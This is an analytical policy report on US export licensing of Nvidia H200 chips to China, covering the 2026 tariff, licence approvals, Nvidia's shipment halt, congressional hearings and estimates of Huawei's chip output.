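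Sending the chips through the United States lets the government collect its 25%. A White House official told Reuters that the United States would charge it as an import tax when the chips arrived from Taiwan, then review the chips and let them go on to China. The tariff came in alongside the export rule and used the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). It falls under Section 232, the part of a 1962 trade law that lets a president tax imports on national security grounds, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses.

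On paper, this avoids both legal problems with the H20 deal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports rather than imports, and a tariff is not a license fee. But the detour means that the H200s leave from an American state. The H20s never did, which was the best defense of the H20 charge. That defense would not be available for the H200s if a court decided that the tariff was really a charge for permission to export.

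### Approvals without many deliveries

Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks was unsure that the plan would work. Citing news reports, he said, "They're rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought Beijing had realized that the sales were meant to weaken Huawei and preferred Chinese chips for that reason. That fits his theory that American competition would hurt Huawei, but it also means Beijing can defeat the policy by refusing to buy.

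The US government kept approving sales. By May 11, 2026, BIS had cleared 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story. The figures include AMD's chips and chips for Chinese companies' affiliates outside China. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000.

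The Defense Department has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because it excludes military users as the Commerce Department defines them, and the Defense Department keeps a separate list. But the Defense Department's identification makes it harder to describe the customers as purely commercial.

Few H200s reached China. On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that he was including Hong Kong. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under case-by-case import licenses, but required each company to keep most of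 its allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most of the chips would have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story. If Nvidia paid the tariff on the full sale price, the Treasury would have collected about $600 million. The $2.4 billion was about half of what Nvidia had made from the much weaker H20 in the few months before the April 2025 ban.

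Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for all of those chips, each would have cost $4,000, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia's China sales in the previous quarter were even smaller. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate is too high. Whatever the stockpile's size, Washington's permission was clearly no longer what limited the trade.

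### The halt in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, Huang resigned over an undisclosed relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, uses advanced chips to provide computing power to Chinese firms over the internet. Its business drew attention to a gap in the controls. The January rule covered remote users of chips exported to China, but not Chinese companies that rented chips located elsewhere.

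The administration moved to close that gap within days by blocking China's remote access to the latest chips, PBS News reported. While Chinese labs could rent newer chips abroad, using H200s in China was only one way to get more compute. Restricting rentals makes the H200 more valuable to them.

Nvidia, meanwhile, had stopped selling the H200. Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors on November 17 that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. A spokesperson said later that week that shipments had stopped despite prior approvals, so the licenses themselves had not forced Nvidia to stop.

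Beijing's import limits are one plausible reason Nvidia stopped. But they had been in place for months, and Nvidia had just had its best quarter for licensed sales to China since the H200 decision, so politics explains the timing better. On the day Kress spoke, Nvidia also announced a committee to oversee its compliance with national security rules and export controls, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), a Russian report that relayed TechCrunch. If Nvidia was trying to calm Congress, it could give up H200 sales to China without losing much, because Beijing was already restricting them.

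Nvidia's board at first ruled out bringing Huang back but reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump had called Huang twice in the meantime, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reported that Nvidia announced new compliance measures on November 30, including a requirement that companies renting out its chips use a tool to check who their users are and where they are. Nvidia also said it would support congressional limits on which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. The article called this a pivot for Huang. Some of the package is less impressive, since Nvidia also promised to apply a Commerce Department licensing rule to data centers around the world.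 Its support for congressional limits is the bigger change, because it had fought such limits a year earlier.

### The hearings

House lawmakers questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Federal investigators were already examining whether chips had been illegally rerouted to China, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

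Huang conceded to the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman and Feldman reported. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having repeatedly lied to the public and to investors, and "perhaps lied to government regulators" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied misleading anyone, saying, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

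Huang's earlier assurances that chips were not reaching China were wrong, as he now accepts. The hearing did not settle whether he knew that when he gave them. Republicans criticized him about as harshly as Warren did. Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board.

### The administration and the defense bill

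Trump has defended Huang throughout. Days before the hearings, he compared Huang to Babe Ruth and said, "we want Babe Ruth on our side." His cabinet is less united. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, according to PBS News' *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026). A week later Bessent said that, with remote access curtailed, "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and sales of older chips needed no further limits, so his complaint seems to be about enforcement rather than the H200 policy. A BIS spokesperson defended the H200 approvals, citing the conditions in the January rule. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

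Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, told the hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". That same day he signaled support for tougher chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three of them to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported:

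- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

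The first of these has become milder. The House version, as Representative Brian Mast introduced it, would have canceled existing licenses, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. By July, Senate negotiators had cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to an article posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). The current version also does not ban the H200. Nvidia could still apply for licenses, though Congress would have a chance to block them. Banks's office says the act would write the January rule's controls into law, which would preserve the compromise that angered the hawks in December 2025.

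At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act, and asked how the company could now support limits. The new measures could still fail, since the GAIN AI Act had also passed the Senate. But House and Senate leaders have already agreed to include them, and the GAIN AI Act failed at that stage. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

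On December 4, Congress was still preparing to release the bill's text. Nvidia had not resumed H200 shipments and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

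## Have export controls strengthened China's chipmakers?

People who say that export controls have backfired often combine two claims. The first is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers and investment they would not otherwise have had. The second is that the extra chips these companies now make replace the compute China lost when it could no longer buy freely from Nvidia. The first could easily be true without the second. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about AI and the compute it needs, not semiconductors. By that standard, a policy that enriched Huawei but left Chinese labs short of chips would still be working. Huang can answer that a richer Huawei will eventually end the shortage, so the case for the controls depends heavily on how long that takes.

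### Market share

In Taipei in May 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% four years earlier to 50%. By October he said it was zero. Outside estimates show a slower decline. Bernstein, a brokerage, put Nvidia's share at about 66% in 2024. IDC, a market research firm, put it at about 55% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, with Chinese suppliers at about 41%. Huang's October figure described sales at that moment, while IDC's covered the whole year, including the H20s Nvidia delivered before the April ban.

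A fall in Nvidia's market share doesn't measure how much compute Chinese companies have replaced. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and local companies sell 5. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and local sales stay at 5, Nvidia's share drops from 95% to 50%, even though local companies have made no more chips and buyers get 10 instead of 100. Chip counts also ignore differences in performance.

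There is better evidence that demand for Chinese chips has grown. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for buyers at home. Chinese manufacturers are also investing. Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines that bond one piece of silicon onto another, and US controls do not cover these machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first six months of that year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

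China hawks say the controls caused little of this growth, because Beijing wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's efforts to years before the AI boom. But Beijing's ambitions did not bring Huawei customers, and Chinese internet companies kept buying from Nvidia for as long as they could. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found it ironic that Washington did much to push American AI chips out of China, when China itself had pushed out Google in the 2010s, partly to help its own companies. The controls gave private companies a commercial reason to do what Beijing wanted, though the AI boom would have raised demand for Chinese chips in any case.

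*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, measures more directly the cost to American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target. These findings support Huang's complaint about lost business and suggest that controls can send more customers to Chinese suppliers than Washington intends. They do not show whether the Chinese suppliers got better at making chips.

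### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. To get the 2026 figure, it worked out how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and how many chips that memory would supply:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
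| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The smuggling estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors and calls them highly speculative.

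Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, the first Hopper chip. The H200 counts as one because it has faster memory but the same peak operations per second. An Ascend 950 counts as about half. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell worldwide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the gap at roughly 25 times.

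But China would not have bought all of Nvidia's output, so the gap overstates what it lost. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, when the controls already barred Nvidia's best chips. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 compute would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Huawei will make that year. Huawei would also have made some of its chips without the controls, so only part of its output is due to them. Even if China would have bought only half that much from Nvidia, Huawei's extra chips would not have made up for the loss.

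Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, a slight overstatement. According to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March.

### What holds Huawei back

Hawks argue that Huawei has plenty of buyers but lacks the means to make more chips. Huawei's September decision to put China first supports this argument, as does the design of its Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory because China could not make enough of the high-bandwidth kind. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of the new Ascend processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

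Many of Huawei's earlier chips relied on foreign parts. The 910C, its leading chip of 2025, contained processors from TSMC, which Huawei obtained through a front company, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei's growth in 2025 therefore partly reflects how well it stockpiled and smuggled these parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026.

Huang's side can reply that the memory shortage will ease. Epoch AI expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Here is how that changes Huawei's position if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone:

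- 2026: Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. 73 × 2.7 = about 200.
- 2028: Nvidia has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. 11 × 9 = about 100.

Huawei is projected to catch up on memory but fall further behind on processors, making about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million for 2030, under deliberately optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. That would still be far behind Nvidia, but at least half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. The shortage could therefore last years rather than decades, which gives some weight to Huang's warning about the long run. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that the controls have made Huawei's progress slower and more expensive.

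Hawks sometimes overstate the gap between Huawei and Nvidia too. The Council on Foreign Relations claimed that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. On Epoch AI's figures, Huawei would need to increase production about 26-fold to match Nvidia's 2026 output. Neither increase is likely by 2027.

### Many weaker chips

Huawei's best way to make up for weak chips is to connect a lot of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack, and a system that links 8,192 chips is due by the end of 2026. This helps explain how Trump could have thought in December 2025 that Huawei matched the H200, since a CloudMatrix provides about 290 H100-equivalents, far more than any eight-chip H200 server. But even the newer Ascend 950DT chip has half the H200's arithmetic speed and about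 five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. Huang was about right when he told Patel, "They use twice as many."

Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed, but in the 8,192-chip system, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links, which can become congested. Congestion matters less for models whose parts exchange mostly very small messages, as many recent ones do. Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

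Linking chips lets a lab do bigger jobs, but even if it works perfectly, it doesn't give China any more chips. A lab that needs two Ascends to match each H200 uses up the supply twice as fast as it would if one were enough. China's plentiful electricity, which Huang often mentions, doesn't add to that supply.

The shortage is visible at China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power from the rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that about 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, or 3% to 12% counting only the uncertainty about Horinger. They found only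 two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China could still have a lot of compute spread over smaller sites, though training a very large model is harder that way.

### Software and the Chinese labs

Huang's argument about CUDA has held up better than his argument about supply. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the Epoch AI report also describes how CANN could catch up. Controls push Chinese labs onto Ascend, the labs find faults, and Huawei fixes them in its software and next chips. The Ascend 950 already has hardware support for the style of programming that CUDA uses.

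DeepSeek's recent work suggests that this has begun. In April 2026 it said its V4 model would have capacity problems until Huawei's Ascend 950 chips arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. It expected to cut prices once they arrived, according to Fortune (2026). On December 1 it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on those chips, which it said were already handling substantial live traffic. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) describes a two-hour sample in which the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced each one at about 138 tokens a second.

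Those speeds would please most users, but the job was made easier because DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, according to *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). That left only about 2,800 new tokens to process in an average request. The number of chips DeepSeek needed to produce an answer also can't be judged from the answer's speed.

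Other Chinese companies can now use DeepSeek's code. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) said most such software had been tuned for CUDA, which made adapting to Ascend slow and costly. DeepSeek's release is close to what Huang warned about. But the code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a foreign company that wants to use DeepSeek's models doesn't need to buy Huawei's hardware. Huawei can still reach such customers without exporting scarce chips. TechNode reported on December 1 that Huawei's cloud business was bringing an Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets.

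Training a model demands more of chips than running it does. In April the South China Morning Post wrote that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to check. If Meituan is right, Ascend and its Chinese rivals can train large models, but that doesn't show that labs would choose them over American chips.

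Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still wanted Nvidia chips. It had agreed to a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped it in November 2026 after Washington restricted remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company had also signed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned Blackwell chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Both sides can use this case, since it suggests that customers would return to Nvidia if they could, as Huang says, and also that leading Chinese labs cannot get the compute they want at home.

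### What $2.4 billion of H200s adds

Hawks conclude that each Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's total compute, because Huawei will sell everything it makes anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that buying 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were much lower but still large compared with Huawei's output.

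Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the H200 at about $27,000. If H200s at that price made up all of its $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026:

- H200s sold: $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips, or 89,000 H100-equivalents
- Huawei's average quarterly output in 2026: 880,000 ÷ 4 = 220,000 H100-equivalents
- H200s relative to Huawei: 89,000 ÷ 220,000 = about 40%

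So one quarter of restricted sales was worth about 40% of what Huawei makes in a quarter, and slightly more than the whole Horinger campus. The result moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | H200s relative to Huawei's quarterly output |
|---|---|
| H200 price of $20,000 | 55% |
| H200 price of $40,000 | 27% |
| Huawei makes a third of its 2026 chips in that quarter | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic | 44% |
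| Only Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 290% |

The last row is the fairest estimate of what Huawei could make without foreign memory, though it leaves out the 750,000 chips with slower memory. If part of the $2.4 billion paid for servers or networking equipment, Nvidia sold fewer chips. Any H200s sitting unused in Hong Kong add no computing power until they are installed, and before November some H200s may only have replaced chips that Chinese labs would have rented abroad. But Nvidia's software is better, so an H200 probably does more work than the comparison implies. Washington had also approved far more chips than Nvidia sold. If all of the roughly 880,000 chips it had cleared by May had been H200s and had reached their buyers, they would have equaled Huawei's output for the year.

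### Selling chips to hold Huawei back

Sacks wanted American chips to take business from Huawei. If China refuses the chips, as he feared it would, Huawei loses no business. If China buys them, its labs gain compute, and Huawei may still lose no business because it already has more orders than it can fill.

The plan could work if Huawei had chips it could not sell. That may happen late in the decade, if Chinese memory production grows as planned. Nvidia would then have to offer something better than the H200, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to have an Ascend chip close to Nvidia's Blackwell B200 in late 2028. Taking customers from Huawei would therefore give Chinese labs even more compute.

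A more promising version would aim at programmers. If CUDA keeps developers loyal, Nvidia might need to sell only enough chips for them to write and test software, and China would gain little compute. The January rule's volume limit allowed far more sales than that. DeepSeek's support for both Ascend and Blackwell also suggests that a lab can keep using Nvidia's chips while it improves Huawei's software. A strict limit on quantity, like the one Moolenaar proposed, would reduce the risk from sales but leave most of the market to Huawei.

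Large sales could still be worthwhile if they slowed Huawei by more than they helped Chinese labs. A year of sales at the rate of the quarter that ended in October would give China about 356,000 H100-equivalents. The sales would have to reduce Huawei's later output by the same amount, which is about a third of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei can make from Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2028. Chinese labs would have had the H200s for a year or two by then. Lost revenue is unlikely to reduce Huawei's output that much while memory and machinery limit its production. Beijing would also have to let Chinese companies buy the chips.
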